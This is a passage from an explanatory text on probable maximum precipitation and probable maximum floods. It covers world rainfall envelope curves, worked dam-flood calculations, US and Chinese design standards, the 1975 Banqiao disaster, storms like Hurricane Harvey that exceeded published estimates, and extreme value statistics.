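| Duration (days) | 1994 curve (mm) | Rainfall in 2007 (mm) | Difference (mm) |
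|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,915 | 1,625 | −290 |
| 2 | 2,671 | 2,463 | −208 |
| 3 | 3,245 | 3,929 | +684 |
| 4 | 3,725 | 4,869 | +1,144 |
| 5 | 4,147 | 4,979 | +832 |
| 6 | 4,526 | 5,075 | +549 |

The measurements look sound. Technicians had calibrated the gauge in December 2006, and checks in January and April 2007 found no problems. The gauge had no wind shield, but strong wind usually makes a gauge catch too little rain, so the true totals may have been higher.

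The storm was extraordinary because very heavy rain continued for four days. The cyclone stayed near the island, and the mountain forced moist air upwards whichever way the wind blew. The rain was not exceptionally intense from hour to hour, and the one-day total was below the world record of 1,825 mm. The storm didn't require a new kind of weather, only a cyclone that took an unusual path past a very wet mountain that happened to have a gauge on it.

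The 1994 curve would still look like a plausible limit if nobody had put a gauge on the volcano in 1968. Hell-Bourg, the next wettest station, recorded 3,264 mm in three days, only about 20 mm above the curve, and its four-day total was below the curve.

We should expect rainfall records to be broken even in a steady climate. Suppose a gauge has run for 50 years and the yearly maximums are independent. Next year is as likely as any of the previous 50 to have the highest value of the 51, so the chance of a new record is 1 in 51. The chance that the record is broken at least once in the next 50 years is one half. Adding gauges has a similar effect, because they measure storms that would otherwise be missed.

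Records would still be broken even if rainfall had a finite maximum, so a broken record doesn't show that no maximum exists. But as records approached a maximum, new ones would beat old ones by smaller and smaller amounts. The four-day record at La Réunion rose by 37%, from 3,551 to 4,869 mm, so the old record can't have been close to a maximum. An envelope curve describes the largest rainfalls measured so far, and it moves up when someone measures a larger one.

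A world envelope is also a poor guide to the maximum rainfall at a particular dam. The National Academies committee notes that such curves have not given engineers a way to set limits for individual places. Few sites have both tropical cyclones and a steep volcano, so the world curve is far too high for most sites.

Some hydrologists have made envelope curves more useful by estimating how likely rainfall or floods are to exceed them. For example, 200 similar gauges that each run for 30 years produce 6,000 station-years of records. If their storms were independent, the largest rainfall among them would have a return period of very roughly 6,000 years at a single gauge. In reality one storm often hits several gauges, so the records contain less information than 6,000 independent station-years would, and the return period should be shorter.

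*An assessment of exceedance probabilities of envelope curves* (Castellarin, Matalas and colleagues, 2007) derives general expressions for the probability that a flood at a given site exceeds a regional envelope. *Probabilistic envelope curves for extreme rainfall events* (Castellarin, Merz and Blöschl, 2009) adapts the approach to rainfall, using 208 gauges in north-central Italy and durations from 15 minutes to 24 hours. It uses the curves to estimate rare rainfalls at places without gauges and checks the results against a separate regional formula. Such an envelope comes with an estimated return period, so an engineer can use it without believing it is a limit.

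## How does a maximum rainfall become a maximum flood and a design rule?

A storm that falls on soaked soil above a full reservoir threatens a dam far more than the same storm after a dry summer, so engineers who turn a PMP into a PMF also have to choose the initial soil and reservoir conditions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates many American hydroelectric dams, defines the PMF as the flood from the most severe combination of conditions that are "reasonably possible" in the drainage basin. Under its guidelines, *Determination of the Probable Maximum Flood* (2001), engineers first calculate how fast water enters the reservoir and then how high the reservoir rises.

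### From rain to inflow

Suppose the dam from the earlier example has a catchment of 1,000 square kilometres. Its PMP is 400 mm in 6 hours, 500 mm in 12 hours and 605 mm in 24 hours, and we will assume 560 mm in 18 hours.

The engineer first tries the storm in several positions over the catchment. A storm centred on the middle usually gives the largest volume of water, but one centred closer to the dam may give a higher peak flow. The example spreads the rain evenly to keep the arithmetic short.

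The PMP depths imply that 400 mm falls in the wettest six hours and 100, 60 and 45 mm in the other three six-hour blocks. The engineer must also choose the order of the blocks, which the depths don't determine. FERC recommends putting the wettest block a little after the middle of the storm and alternating the others around it, which gives 45, 100, 400 and 60 mm.

Some of the rain soaks into the ground. FERC tells engineers to treat the soil as already saturated, so that it absorbs water only at its slowest rate. In Australia, engineers typically assume that the ground absorbs nothing at the start and 1 mm an hour after that (Nathan 2021, *What Is the PMF?*). At that rate, the four six-hour blocks lose 6 mm each, or 24 mm in total, and 581 of the 605 mm runs off. One millimetre over 1,000 square kilometres is a million cubic metres, so the runoff is 581 million cubic metres.

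The last step is to work out when that water arrives, which engineers usually do with a unit hydrograph. The US agriculture department's *National Engineering Handbook* (2007) defines this as the flow over time produced by one inch of runoff, spread uniformly over the catchment, from rain of a given duration. The method assumes that twice the runoff gives twice the flow. Suppose 20% of the runoff from any block reaches the reservoir within the same six hours, 40% in the next six, and 25% and 15% in the two six-hour periods after that.

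| Hours | Rain (mm) | Runoff (mm) | Reaching the reservoir (mm) | Average inflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 45 | 39 | 7.8 | 361 |
| 6–12 | 100 | 94 | 34.4 | 1,593 |
| 12–18 | 400 | 394 | 126.2 | 5,840 |
| 18–24 | 60 | 54 | 197.8 | 9,155 |
| 24–30 | 0 | 0 | 134.2 | 6,213 |
| 30–36 | 0 | 0 | 72.6 | 3,361 |
| 36–42 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 375 |

The peak comes in the fourth row, where 40% of the 394 mm, 20% of the 54 mm, 25% of the 94 mm and 15% of the 39 mm add up to 197.8 mm. That is 197.8 million cubic metres in 21,600 seconds, or 9,155 cubic metres per second.

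Snowmelt can add to the flood. Where there may be snow on the ground during the storm's season, FERC has engineers assume a 100-year snowpack and the warmest spell on record in which rain fell while snow was on the ground. West of the Continental Divide, they must also test the reverse, a 100-year rainfall on a "probable maximum" snowpack.

### From inflow to water level

Engineers then route the flood through the reservoir by adding the inflow to the stored volume and subtracting the outflow in each period. Suppose the reservoir covers 20 square kilometres and the spillway releases at most 6,000 cubic metres per second. Between hours 18 and 30, inflow exceeds that rate by about 73 million cubic metres, and the water rises 3.6 metres. If the top of the dam is 3 metres above the starting level, the flood overtops it, though it would not have done so if the reservoir had started one metre lower.

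The starting level therefore matters, and FERC accepts several ways of choosing it. One is to start the reservoir at its highest normal level for the year. Another is to start at the normal level for the season and run a 100-year storm through the reservoir, ending three days before the PMP begins. Engineers may not assume that operators will empty the reservoir ahead of the storm unless that is their documented practice.

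### Where judgement enters

The peak inflow in the example depends on the assumptions. If the wettest block came first, the peak would fall to about 8,170 cubic metres per second. If the soil absorbed 4 mm an hour, roughly the slowest rate for a sandy loam, the peak would be about 8,320. If the water arrived sooner, with 30, 45, 20 and 5% in successive blocks, the peak would be about 9,920.

The arrival times are especially hard to check. Engineers calibrate the unit hydrograph on recorded floods, which usually have return periods of less than 100 years. Water runs off faster in rain as intense as the PMP, so engineers have to shorten the delay between the rain and the flood by an amount they can't confirm from any local flood.

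Loss rates present a similar problem, which *Determination of the Probable Maximum Flood* illustrates with an example much like this one. Suppose 70% of a catchment can absorb 100 mm of rain an hour and the rest only 12.5 mm. When 25 mm falls in an hour, only the less absorbent ground sheds water, and the runoff averages 3.75 mm over the whole catchment. An engineer who calibrates a simple model on that storm will conclude that the catchment absorbs 21.25 mm an hour. Although the model fits the recorded storm exactly, it predicts 78.75 mm of runoff when 100 mm falls in an hour, three times the true figure of 26.25 mm.

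### Compounded conservatism

An engineer who is unsure about each of these choices will be tempted to take the severe option every time. Suppose the PMP has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any year, and that the severe options for soil wetness, reservoir level and storm pattern each occur in one great storm in ten. If the three are independent, they occur together in one great storm in 1,000, and the whole combination has an annual chance of 1 in 100 million.

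This somewhat overstates the effect. Earlier rain causes both wet soil and full reservoirs, so they tend to occur together. A heavier storm in milder conditions could produce an equally large flood. The PMF is still likely to be much rarer than the PMP. Nathan compares the PMF with a "PMP Flood", which engineers calculate from the same rain under conditions chosen so that the flood is as rare as the rain. In Nathan's example, the PMF is 1.8 times as large as the PMP Flood.

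Both FERC and Nathan warn against combining very unlikely conditions, though Nathan still considers some conservatism prudent. Neither gives a formula for how much conservatism is enough, so two careful engineers can calculate quite different PMFs from the same PMP.

A single lenient assumption can outweigh all these cautious ones. FERC's procedure assumes that every dam upstream survives the PMF. If a dam upstream of the invented reservoir held 100 million cubic metres and failed, emptying in two hours, it would release an average of about 13,900 cubic metres per second, about 1.5 times the peak inflow in the table. No realistic adjustment to the soil or the storm pattern would make up for omitting that failure.

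### Which dams must pass the PMF?

In the United States, the rules vary among states and federal agencies. The national guidance, FEMA's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), recommends the probable maximum flood (PMF) for high-hazard dams and the 1,000-year flood for dams whose failure would cause serious damage but probably no deaths. For the remaining dams, it recommends the 100-year flood, or a smaller one if the engineer can justify it.

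A dam's owner can argue for a smaller design flood by showing that a failure during a larger flood would add little harm. If a flood would already have inundated every house in the valley, the extra water from a collapsing dam may do no further harm, and the spillway need not handle anything bigger. For a high-hazard dam, FEMA advises against using this argument to justify a design flood smaller than the 500-year flood.

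FEMA also wants agencies to stop using fractions such as half the PMF, which were still fairly common in 2013. The PMF is rarer in some places than in others, so half of it might be a 500-year flood at one dam and a 5,000-year flood at another.

China sets two floods for each dam. The dam must operate normally through the smaller "design" flood and survive the larger "check" flood with damage only to minor parts. The Ministry of Water Resources' *Standard for Rank Classification and Flood Protection Criteria* (2017) ranks projects by criteria including reservoir size, power output, and the people and farmland they protect. FEMA, by contrast, wants American agencies to stop using size, because a small dam above a town can be more dangerous than a huge one in an unpopulated area.

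| Standard | Most important dams | Least important dams |
|---|---|---|
| United States, FEMA guidance | PMF | 100-year flood or less |
| China, earth and rock dams in hilly areas (check flood) | PMF, or 5,000- to 10,000-year flood | 200- to 300-year flood |
| China, concrete and masonry dams in hilly areas (check flood) | 2,000- to 5,000-year flood | 100- to 200-year flood |

The Chinese standard is stricter for earth dams because they are more vulnerable to overtopping. If a top-ranked earth dam's failure would be exceptionally disastrous, the check flood must be either the PMF or the 10,000-year flood. The standard thus treats a supposed maximum and a flood with a stated probability as interchangeable. For the Three Gorges Dam, engineers used the 10,000-year flood plus 10%.

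In Australian guidance, the choice between the PMP Flood and the PMF depends on the purpose. According to Nathan, engineers should use the PMP Flood to assess risk because it has the same probability as the rain. For emergency planning, where they need only an upper limit, a PMF based on simple, severe assumptions is enough. When they design a dam to the PMF, they have to justify each assumption more carefully.

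### Banqiao, August 1975

The PMF entered Chinese practice after one of the worst dam disasters in history, at Banqiao in Henan province. The earth dam there dated from the early 1950s. Its engineers designed it without a PMF, using a calculated 100-year flood of 3,300 cubic metres per second, and checked it against a calculated 1,000-year flood of 4,236.

On 5 August 1975 the remains of Typhoon Nina reached the area and almost stopped moving. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Typhoon Nina and the August 1975 Flood over Central China*, report that one gauge recorded 1,605 mm in three days, 1,005 mm of it on 7 August. Inflow to the Banqiao reservoir peaked at 13,000 cubic metres per second, and the spillway could release only 1,700. The water rose 0.3 metres above the top of the dam, which collapsed at about one in the morning on 8 August.

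The flood from the breach peaked at 78,100 cubic metres per second, six times the inflow that had caused it. Another large dam, Shimantan, and 62 smaller ones also failed. Yang and colleagues estimate that flooding killed 26,000 people and that famine and disease killed roughly 100,000 more.

At a national conference later that year, officials blamed low safety standards and called for large, medium and important small reservoirs to withstand the PMF. Wang (2006), in *The Main Cause and Lesson of "August 1975" Dam-breaking Floods*, argues instead that the standard was adequate but the dam's designers had too few years of data and calculated a 1,000-year flood that was far too small. Engineers later estimated that the 1975 inflow was only about a 600-year flood, so a dam that could pass the true 1,000-year flood would have survived. The error was worse at Shimantan, where later studies put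 the return period of the nominal 500-year flood at barely 10 years.

Wang argues that the American method would have exposed the danger. In 1963 a storm in the Hai River basin, farther north, dropped more rain over a comparable area than Banqiao received in 1975. Moving that storm to Banqiao, even without scaling it up for moisture, would have given a much larger flood than the one the engineers had checked the dam against. This is good evidence for storm transposition, but someone would first have had to decide that such a storm could occur that far south.

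Better calculations might not have been enough to save Banqiao. In the early 1970s engineers rechecked the dam and proposed raising it slightly, which Wang thinks might have prevented the failure. A senior official objected that the reservoir had run for more than twenty years without trouble, and the proposal went no further.

Wang also thinks the reform went too far. The new rules required every PMF to be at least as large as the 10,000-year flood on a statistical curve, even if the meteorological estimate was lower. Engineers rechecked existing reservoirs against the new standards and found a large share deficient. Repairing them would have cost far more than the state could afford.

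### For and against a fixed maximum

The main advantage of a fixed maximum is that it is practical to apply. A regulator responsible for thousands of dams can get a yes-or-no answer on whether each one passes the PMF, without having to defend the difference between a 1-in-100,000 flood and a 1-in-a-million flood or tell a town how many deaths are acceptable. FEMA notes that such standards are inexpensive to check and easy to explain, and most state regulators still prefer them. A court can also compare a spillway with a published figure more easily than it can judge a probability model. However, FEMA warns that an owner who meets the minimum standard can still be sued if a larger flood destroys the dam.

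Regulators are divided, despite the good safety record that the National Academies describe. *Extreme floods do occur* cites a 2012 FEMA survey in which only 51% of state and federal dam regulators thought it reasonable to require high-hazard dams to meet the PMP or PMF.

One objection to the rule is that it shifts the dispute to the PMP estimate. An owner facing an expensive new spillway can commission a PMP study for that site. FEMA found that such studies often give values 5 to 25% below the federal figures, and that some give less than half the federal value. Better data may justify many of these reductions, but how much the owner must spend now depends on judgements made in estimating the PMP.

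Passing the test can also add to the false assurance that the word "maximum" already gives, because a dam that can safely release any flood may still fail in an earthquake or from water seeping through its foundations.

The most serious objection to a fixed maximum is that it takes little account of consequences. FEMA's high-hazard class begins at one expected death, so a dam above a single farmhouse and a dam above a city start with the same requirement. An owner may spend millions preparing for a flood that will almost certainly never come while leaving a leaking embankment unrepaired. Risk-informed methods, which FERC's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) contrast with the traditional single upper bound, consider the full range of floods and the consequences of each.

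Meeting the standard can make people less safe. A wider spillway protects the dam in an extreme flood, but it may also release more water in the moderate floods that people downstream will experience. Raising the dam avoids that problem, but the reservoir then holds more water during an extreme flood, so a failure releases a larger wave.

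## Have real storms exceeded published maxima?

A few well-documented storms have exceeded published PMPs, mostly by small margins. In 1983 a storm near Prescott, Arizona, dropped 14% more rain than one of the federal estimates for the area. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey's rainfall exceeded the federal estimates for large areas of Texas by 2 to 3%. Other supposed exceedances come from comparing a storm with the wrong PMP.

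### What counts as an exceedance

A fair comparison uses the same duration and area for the storm and the PMP. The 780 mm at Smethport in 1942 was a reading at a single point, and the six-hour average over the wettest 26 square kilometres was 627 mm. The federal PMP for that area and duration is about 647 mm, which is far below the point reading but slightly above the average.

The estimate should also be older than the storm, because a PMP should already cover the storms in its own catalogue. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on mountain rainfall notes that a 1973 PMP curve for the Tennessee Valley did not cover the 1947 rainfall at Holt, Missouri, even though it was among the data used to derive the curve.

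Analysts must also distinguish the rain that fell from the total after moisture maximization. Suppose a storm drops 90% of the PMP, and the standard method scales it up by 1.2. The result is 108% of the PMP, so under the method's own rules the estimate should rise, even though the rain that fell did not exceed it.

Finally, the measurement error has to be smaller than the margin by which the storm appears to exceed the PMP. If radar estimates put a storm's rainfall 3% above the PMP, the actual rainfall may not have exceeded it.

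### Comparisons across many storms

The most thorough comparison is *Comparison of Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation With Greatest Observed Rainfalls* (1980), a NOAA report by John Riedel and Louis Schreiner of the National Weather Service. They found 243 storms that had reached at least half of the PMP for some combination of area and duration. Of these, 177 were east of the 105th meridian, which runs near Denver, and 66 were west of the Continental Divide.

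Far fewer came close to the PMP. The table counts cases for areas of 26 square kilometres and durations of 6 and 24 hours, so one storm can appear twice.

| Rainfall as a share of PMP | Cases in the East | Cases in the West |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 59 | 77 |
| 60% or more | 32 | 39 |
| 70% or more | 19 | 13 |
| 80% or more | 7 | 4 |
| 90% or more | 3 | 0 |

The three cases in the bottom row come from Smethport and from a 1935 storm at Cherry Creek, Colorado, where 610 mm fell in less than six hours. All three are point readings above the PMP. When Riedel and Schreiner used averages over 26 square kilometres instead, the six-hour figures fell to 97% of the PMP for Smethport and 89% for Cherry Creek.

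The counts may also be too low, because the two meteorologists usually compared only the largest reading from each storm with the PMP. In January 1943, a storm in southern California dropped 655 mm in 24 hours at Hoegees Camp, or 76% of the PMP there. A few miles away, Mount Wilson received only 516 mm, but this was 82% of its lower PMP.

This comparison could hardly have found many exceedances, because the Weather Service had already used Smethport and the other largest storms to set the eastern PMPs it published in 1978. The table shows roughly how far most great storms fall below the few largest, but it provides little evidence of how well the estimates would hold for new storms.

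John Harrison, a dam engineer, gave a conference talk in 2001 called "PMPs Never Happen – or Do They?" According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, he listed at least two storms that had exceeded the 1978 estimates and more than half a dozen that had approached them.

Neither exceedance passes the tests above. One was Smethport, and the other was at Haynes Camp in California, which the 1978 estimates do not cover. Harrison's later paper, *Extreme Events*, plots point rainfalls from across the country against PMPs for central Pennsylvania and the Gulf Coast. The graph shows the scale of these storms well, but most of the points are far from the places whose PMPs it shows. His example of Hurricane Agnes in 1972 is more useful because it compares averages. Agnes reached 84% of the PMP over about 130,000 square kilometres centred near Zerbe, Pennsylvania.

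### Hurricane Harvey, 2017

Hurricane Harvey stalled near the Texas coast in August 2017, and the wettest area received more than 1,500 mm of rain in five days. The storm is the best test so far of the 1978 estimates, because it came after them and meteorologists measured it with radar and a dense network of gauges.

Kao, DeNeale and Watson (2019), in *Hurricane Harvey Highlights the Challenge of Estimating Probable Maximum Precipitation*, searched the radar-based rainfall maps for the wettest ellipse of each size and compared the rain that fell there, without maximizing it, with PMP estimates. Kappel and Hultstrand (2018), in *Hurricane Harvey*, compared maximized rainfall with newer PMP estimates that their company, Applied Weather Associates, had produced for Texas in 2016.

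| Duration | Area (km²) | Rainfall used | PMP compared | Share of PMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 13,000 | 805 mm, as it fell | 780 mm (1978) | 103% |
| 72 hours | 26,000 | 686 mm, as it fell | 673 mm (1978) | 102% |
| 96 hours | 52,000 | Maximized | Texas, 2016 | 100.6% |
| 120 hours | 52,000 | Maximized | Texas, 2016 | 104.4% |

The margins over the 1978 estimates are small enough that errors in the radar rainfall could account for them. But *A Detailed Rainfall Analysis and Probabilistic Perspective of Hurricane Harvey's Extraordinary Rainfall*, which used radar and more than 2,000 gauge reports, also found that Harvey exceeded PMP over large areas and long durations.

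Harvey had almost as much moisture as the method allows, so maximizing its rainfall raised the total only slightly. Kappel and Hultstrand give the maximization factor as 1.02 in their text and 1.04 in their worksheet. Dividing the maximized rainfall by these factors puts the actual rainfall 0.4 to 2.4% above the Texas PMP at 120 hours and slightly below it at 96 hours. The 1978 estimates stop at 72 hours, so they don't cover the durations at which Harvey was most extreme.

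Over small areas, Harvey's rainfall stayed below the PMP. The gauge where Interstate 45 crosses Clear Creek recorded 1,204 mm in four days, 95% of the PMP, according to the Harris County Flood Control District's *Interim Hurricane Harvey Report*. *Hurricane Harvey Precipitation Totals and Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates* (Talbot and Samad, 2018) found that rainfall at several places in southeastern Texas was below the PMPs used to design nuclear plants along the Gulf Coast.

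Texas PMP studies estimate a separate maximum for each type of storm and use the largest. Harvey's rainfall far exceeded the previous maximum for tropical storms in its region, and Applied Weather Associates later raised that maximum. The overall PMP was much less affected because it was already based on larger estimates for other types of storm.

No high-hazard dam failed, but four other dams did, all of which the legislature had exempted from state safety rules. State officials contacted the owners of 340 dams, and only one owner of a high-hazard dam reported damage, from spillway erosion. Kappel and Hultstrand credit good design and practice, "as well as luck".

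However, most dams did not face rain above their own PMP. The median high-hazard dam in the United States has a catchment of about 21 square kilometres, according to the National Academies, and Harvey exceeded the 1978 estimates over areas hundreds of times larger. Many owners of small dams in Texas said that a storm in April 2016, which dropped more than 430 mm in a few hours, had been worse for them.

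### Prescott, the Carolinas and Ida

The Prescott storm of September 1983 exceeded its estimate by a wider margin. Its heaviest six-hour rainfall across 100 square kilometres was 1.14 times the PMP for general storms, the weather systems that bring rain to large areas. The storm breached several small dams.

In the western states, engineers also use a separate PMP for local thunderstorms. For six-hour rainfall over small areas, this local PMP is higher than the general-storm PMP across much of the West. The Prescott storm shows that the general-storm estimate was too low, but a dam designed for the larger of the two PMPs may still have been able to handle more rain than fell.

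In October 2015, many places in South Carolina received more than 500 mm of rain in three days, and the wettest received nearly 711 mm. Fifty dams failed, most of them with catchments smaller than 80 square kilometres. The rain exceeded the 1,000-year depth for durations of two to seven days, but that depth is much lower than the PMP. For 24-hour rainfall in the eastern United States, Riedel and Schreiner found that the PMP was four to six times the 100-year depth. A storm can therefore destroy dozens of dams without coming near the PMP, especially if their owners did not build them to withstand the PMP.

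Hurricane Florence brought even more rain to the Carolinas in September 2018. Kappel's *Recent Extreme Rainfall in the Southeastern US* reports more than 1,000 mm around Wilmington, North Carolina. The National Academies committee thinks Florence and three earlier hurricanes could significantly change the region's PMPs, because those estimates date from 1978. Florence may therefore lead to a higher PMP without having exceeded the current one.

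The same committee describes the rain from Hurricane Ida's remnants in 2021 as "PMP-magnitude". This puts Ida in the same class as the storms used to set PMPs, which is a weaker claim than saying it exceeded one.

Two famous storms outside the United States, at Banqiao in 1975 and La Réunion in 2007, do not test a PMP. Engineers at Banqiao had not calculated one, and the La Réunion cyclone exceeded a world envelope curve rather than a PMP. Under Australian guidelines, engineers should not treat PMP estimates as theoretical limits, because storms may conceivably exceed them.

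### What does an exceedance prove?

If 805 mm of rain falls where the estimated maximum was 780 mm, and the measurement is right, then the estimate was too low. The true maximum, if there is one, must be at least 805 mm, but the storm doesn't show whether it is closer to 850 mm or 2,000 mm. It also doesn't prove that there is no maximum.

When a storm exceeds a published PMP, meteorologists usually treat the old value as incorrect and raise it. This is sensible, because nobody should design dams for less rain than has already fallen. But it removes the exceedance from later comparisons. Once the catalogue includes Harvey and the Texas PMP has risen to cover it, a new study like Riedel and Schreiner's would find that Harvey was below the PMP. A reader who saw only that study might think no storm had ever exceeded the estimates.

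It is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that a maximum exists. When storms stay below the PMP, engineers can conclude that the estimate is safe. When a storm roughly equals it, they can call the estimate realistic, as Kappel and Hultstrand do for Harvey. When a storm exceeds it, they can raise the estimate and keep the concept. Each response is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that no storm could refute the claim. A particular PMP can still be tested, and Harvey's rainfall over 13,000 square kilometres seems to have exceeded the published value.

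Revisions can also lower the maxima. The National Academies found that several newer state estimates in the East are 20 to 60% below the 1978 figures, largely because analysts restricted where they assumed the Smethport storm could occur. If a future storm drops 70% of the 1978 PMP at a site where the state estimate is 40% lower than the 1978 figure, it will exceed the state's maximum by about 17% but remain 30% below the federal one. As states adopt lower estimates, we should expect more exceedances even if storms don't change.

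### How many exceedances should we expect?

An exceedance is much less surprising if a PMP is a very rare rainfall and not a limit. Suppose a country has N regions whose extreme storms are effectively independent, and the PMP in each has an annual exceedance probability of p. The expected number of exceedances per year is then N × p. With 1,000 regions and a p of 1 in 100,000, that is 0.01 a year, or an average of one a century somewhere in the country, although the average interval in any one region would be 100,000 years.

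Nobody knows N exactly, because one storm can cover several neighbouring regions and set extremes at several durations, but we can estimate it roughly from less extreme storms. The National Weather Service's *Exceedance Probability Analysis for Selected Storm Events* lists 45 American storms between September 2009 and August 2025 that brought rain with an annual probability of 1 in 500 or less to a large area. That is about 2.8 storms a year, so if N ÷ 500 = 2.8, N is about 1,400. The list covers only selected storms, so the true figure is probably higher.

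Over 50 years, 1,400 regions give 70,000 region-years, and the expected numbers are:

| Annual exceedance probability of the PMP | Expected exceedances in 50 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.007 | 0.7% |

Harvey and Prescott both exceeded the PMP in roughly this period. If the PMP is a 1-in-100,000 rainfall, the chance of two or more exceedances is about 16%, so these storms would be unusual but not alarming. If it is a 1-in-a-million rainfall, the chance is about 0.2%, and we should suspect that PMP rainfalls are more common than that. This calculation is crude because it treats every PMP as equally rare, and tripling N would make the 1-in-a-million figure noticeably more plausible.

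Under the traditional definition, a single exceedance proves a PMP wrong. The definition that the National Academies proposed in 2024 would give each PMP a stated probability of being exceeded, so regulators could count exceedances across the country and check whether there are too many or too few. Too few exceedances would suggest that owners are paying for unnecessarily large spillways.

### The safety record and the missing storms

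Practitioners reply, with good reason, that exceedances are rare and the method has served well. Only around 1% of the 675 storms that Riedel and Schreiner studied, from about a century of eastern records, came within 20% of the PMP. The known exceedances are mostly small, and the severe assumptions that engineers make when turning a PMP into a PMF can absorb a few per cent of extra rain. But Kao and colleagues conclude from Harvey that designs based on PMP should not be regarded as overly conservative.

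Practitioners also have to persuade people that such storms happen. *Living Near Dams*, the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' booklet for dam owners and communities, lists the belief that PMP "can never happen" as a common misconception about dams.

But the number of known exceedances depends on how many storms people have measured. Harrison notes that no official station recorded more than 208 mm at Smethport. That is about a third of the six-hour PMP, so without the survey of jars and buckets, the recorded rainfall might not have reached even Riedel and Schreiner's 50% threshold. The survey began because James Stewart, a power company engineer, saw the flood damage and doubted the official readings. In a West Virginia storm the following year, six gauges recorded between 8 and 127 mm, while as much as 381 mm fell in two hours nearby.

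When investigators asked people around Smethport for rainfall readings, about one in 12 to 15 could provide one in the country, compared with one in 200 to 300 in the towns. The emptier western states often had too few people to ask. For at least 20 of the 66 western storms, Riedel and Schreiner's highest figure came from a regular weather station, and nobody had searched for a higher one.

The official network was far too sparse to supply the missing rainfall measurements. In 1980 the eastern region had about 6,500 rainfall stations, or one for every 800 square kilometres. A storm core that covers 26 square kilometres and falls at random would have about a 1 in 30 chance of containing a gauge.

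Some of the storms that the National Academies committee inferred from river floods, without rainfall measurements, may also have exceeded the PMP.

Small areas should also have the most exceedances. The eastern region contains about 200,000 patches of 26 square kilometres. If each patch had a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of rainfall above its PMP for a given duration, about two patches would have such rainfall each year, or about 80 over 40 years, though one storm might account for several. Yet none of the comparisons above includes an eastern exceedance over an area this small since 1978. Either rainfall above the PMP for small areas is much rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year, or it has fallen where nobody was measuring. Radar should make it easier to tell which. This matters because half of all high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 26 square kilometres.

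## Can data show that a hazard has a finite maximum?

Data can show that a hazard probably has a maximum if that maximum lies close to events already on record. If it lies far above them, no realistic number of observations can show whether it exists. Rainfall records mostly point to a distribution with no upper limit. Temperature records often point to a limit, but in June 2021 temperatures during a heatwave in western North America rose well above the limits that a standard method derives from all the earlier data.

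### Two distributions for extremes

Extreme value analysis rests on a theorem that Boris Gnedenko put on a firm footing in 1943. Suppose we take the largest of many independent values, such as a year's daily rainfalls, and rescale it suitably. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a fixed shape as the number of values grows, the shape must belong to one family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution that Koutsoyiannis fitted to Hershfield's data:

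P(annual maximum ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location parameter μ shifts the curve up or down, and the scale parameter σ stretches it. The shape parameter ξ is negative for a bounded tail, zero for a light one (the Gumbel distribution) and positive for a heavy one. Some hydrologists reverse the sign of ξ, which can cause confusion when comparing papers.

Annual maxima waste data, because the second-largest storm of a wet year may exceed the largest storm of a dry one. Analysts can instead choose a high threshold u and use every value above it. The amounts x by which those values exceed the threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

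P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape parameter is the same as before, and σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ). Choosing the threshold requires some judgement, since a high one leaves few observations and a low one includes ordinary rain.

### The endpoint and the rare depth

Rearranging the GEV formula gives the depth z that has an annual exceedance probability of p:

z = μ − (σ/ξ) × [1 − (−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ)]

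Take a gauge with μ = 60 mm, σ = 20 mm and ξ = −0.1, and let p be 1 in 10,000. Then −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly 0.0001, which to the power 0.1 is 0.398. The depth is 60 + 200 × (1 − 0.398), or about 180 mm. As p shrinks towards zero, the term in powers of p vanishes, which leaves the upper endpoint:

upper endpoint = μ − σ/ξ, for negative ξ

Here the upper limit is 60 + 200 = 260 mm. The generalized Pareto distribution gives the same limit. With a threshold of 100 mm, σᵤ is 16 mm, so the limit is 100 + 16/0.1 = 260 mm.

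The table keeps μ and σ fixed and changes only ξ.

| ξ | 100-year depth (mm) | 10,000-year depth (mm) | Million-year depth (mm) | Endpoint (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 120 | 144 | 154 | 160 |
| −0.1 | 134 | 180 | 210 | 260 |
| −0.02 | 148 | 228 | 301 | 1,060 |
| 0 | 152 | 244 | 336 | None |
| +0.1 | 177 | 362 | 656 | None |

Moving ξ from −0.1 to −0.02 raises the 10,000-year depth by about a quarter and quadruples the endpoint. At ξ = −0.001 the endpoint would be 20 metres of rain in a day, while the 10,000-year depth would be only 243 mm. The endpoint is so sensitive because its formula has ξ in the denominator, so it grows without limit as ξ approaches zero.

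The National Academies committee found the same pattern with daily rainfall from Berkeley, California. It also pointed out that the endpoint is easiest to use when ξ is strongly negative, which is when a designer needs it least. In the top row of the table, for example, the endpoint is only 6 mm above the million-year depth.

### How well does a record determine ξ?

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013), in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, fitted the GEV distribution to the wettest day of each year at 15,137 gauges around the world, with records of 40 to 163 years. They also split the longer records to see how estimates of the shape parameter depend on record length. By their fitted formula, the standard deviation of the estimates across gauges is about 0.13 for 50-year records and 0.10 for 100-year records. Some of this spread reflects real differences between places, whose standard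 deviation they put at 0.045. Removing that part leaves a sampling error of roughly 0.12 for 50 years and 0.08 for 100 years.

Suppose a 100-year record at the invented gauge gives a shape parameter estimate of exactly zero. Two sampling errors on either side give a range of about −0.17 to +0.17. Even if μ and σ were known perfectly, the 10,000-year depth could be anywhere from about 153 to 505 mm across that range, which is already a problem for a dam designer. The upper limit on rainfall depth could be as low as 178 mm, or there might be no limit.

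Longer records help slowly, because the sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length. To distinguish ξ = −0.02 from zero, we would want a sampling error of about 0.01, which would take about 7,000 years of observations in an unchanging climate. For ξ = −0.002, with an endpoint of about 10 metres, it would take 700,000 years. Analysts can combine data from many gauges, but they then have to assume that ξ is the same at every gauge, or at least that it varies between gauges in a known pattern.

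### Testing for an endpoint

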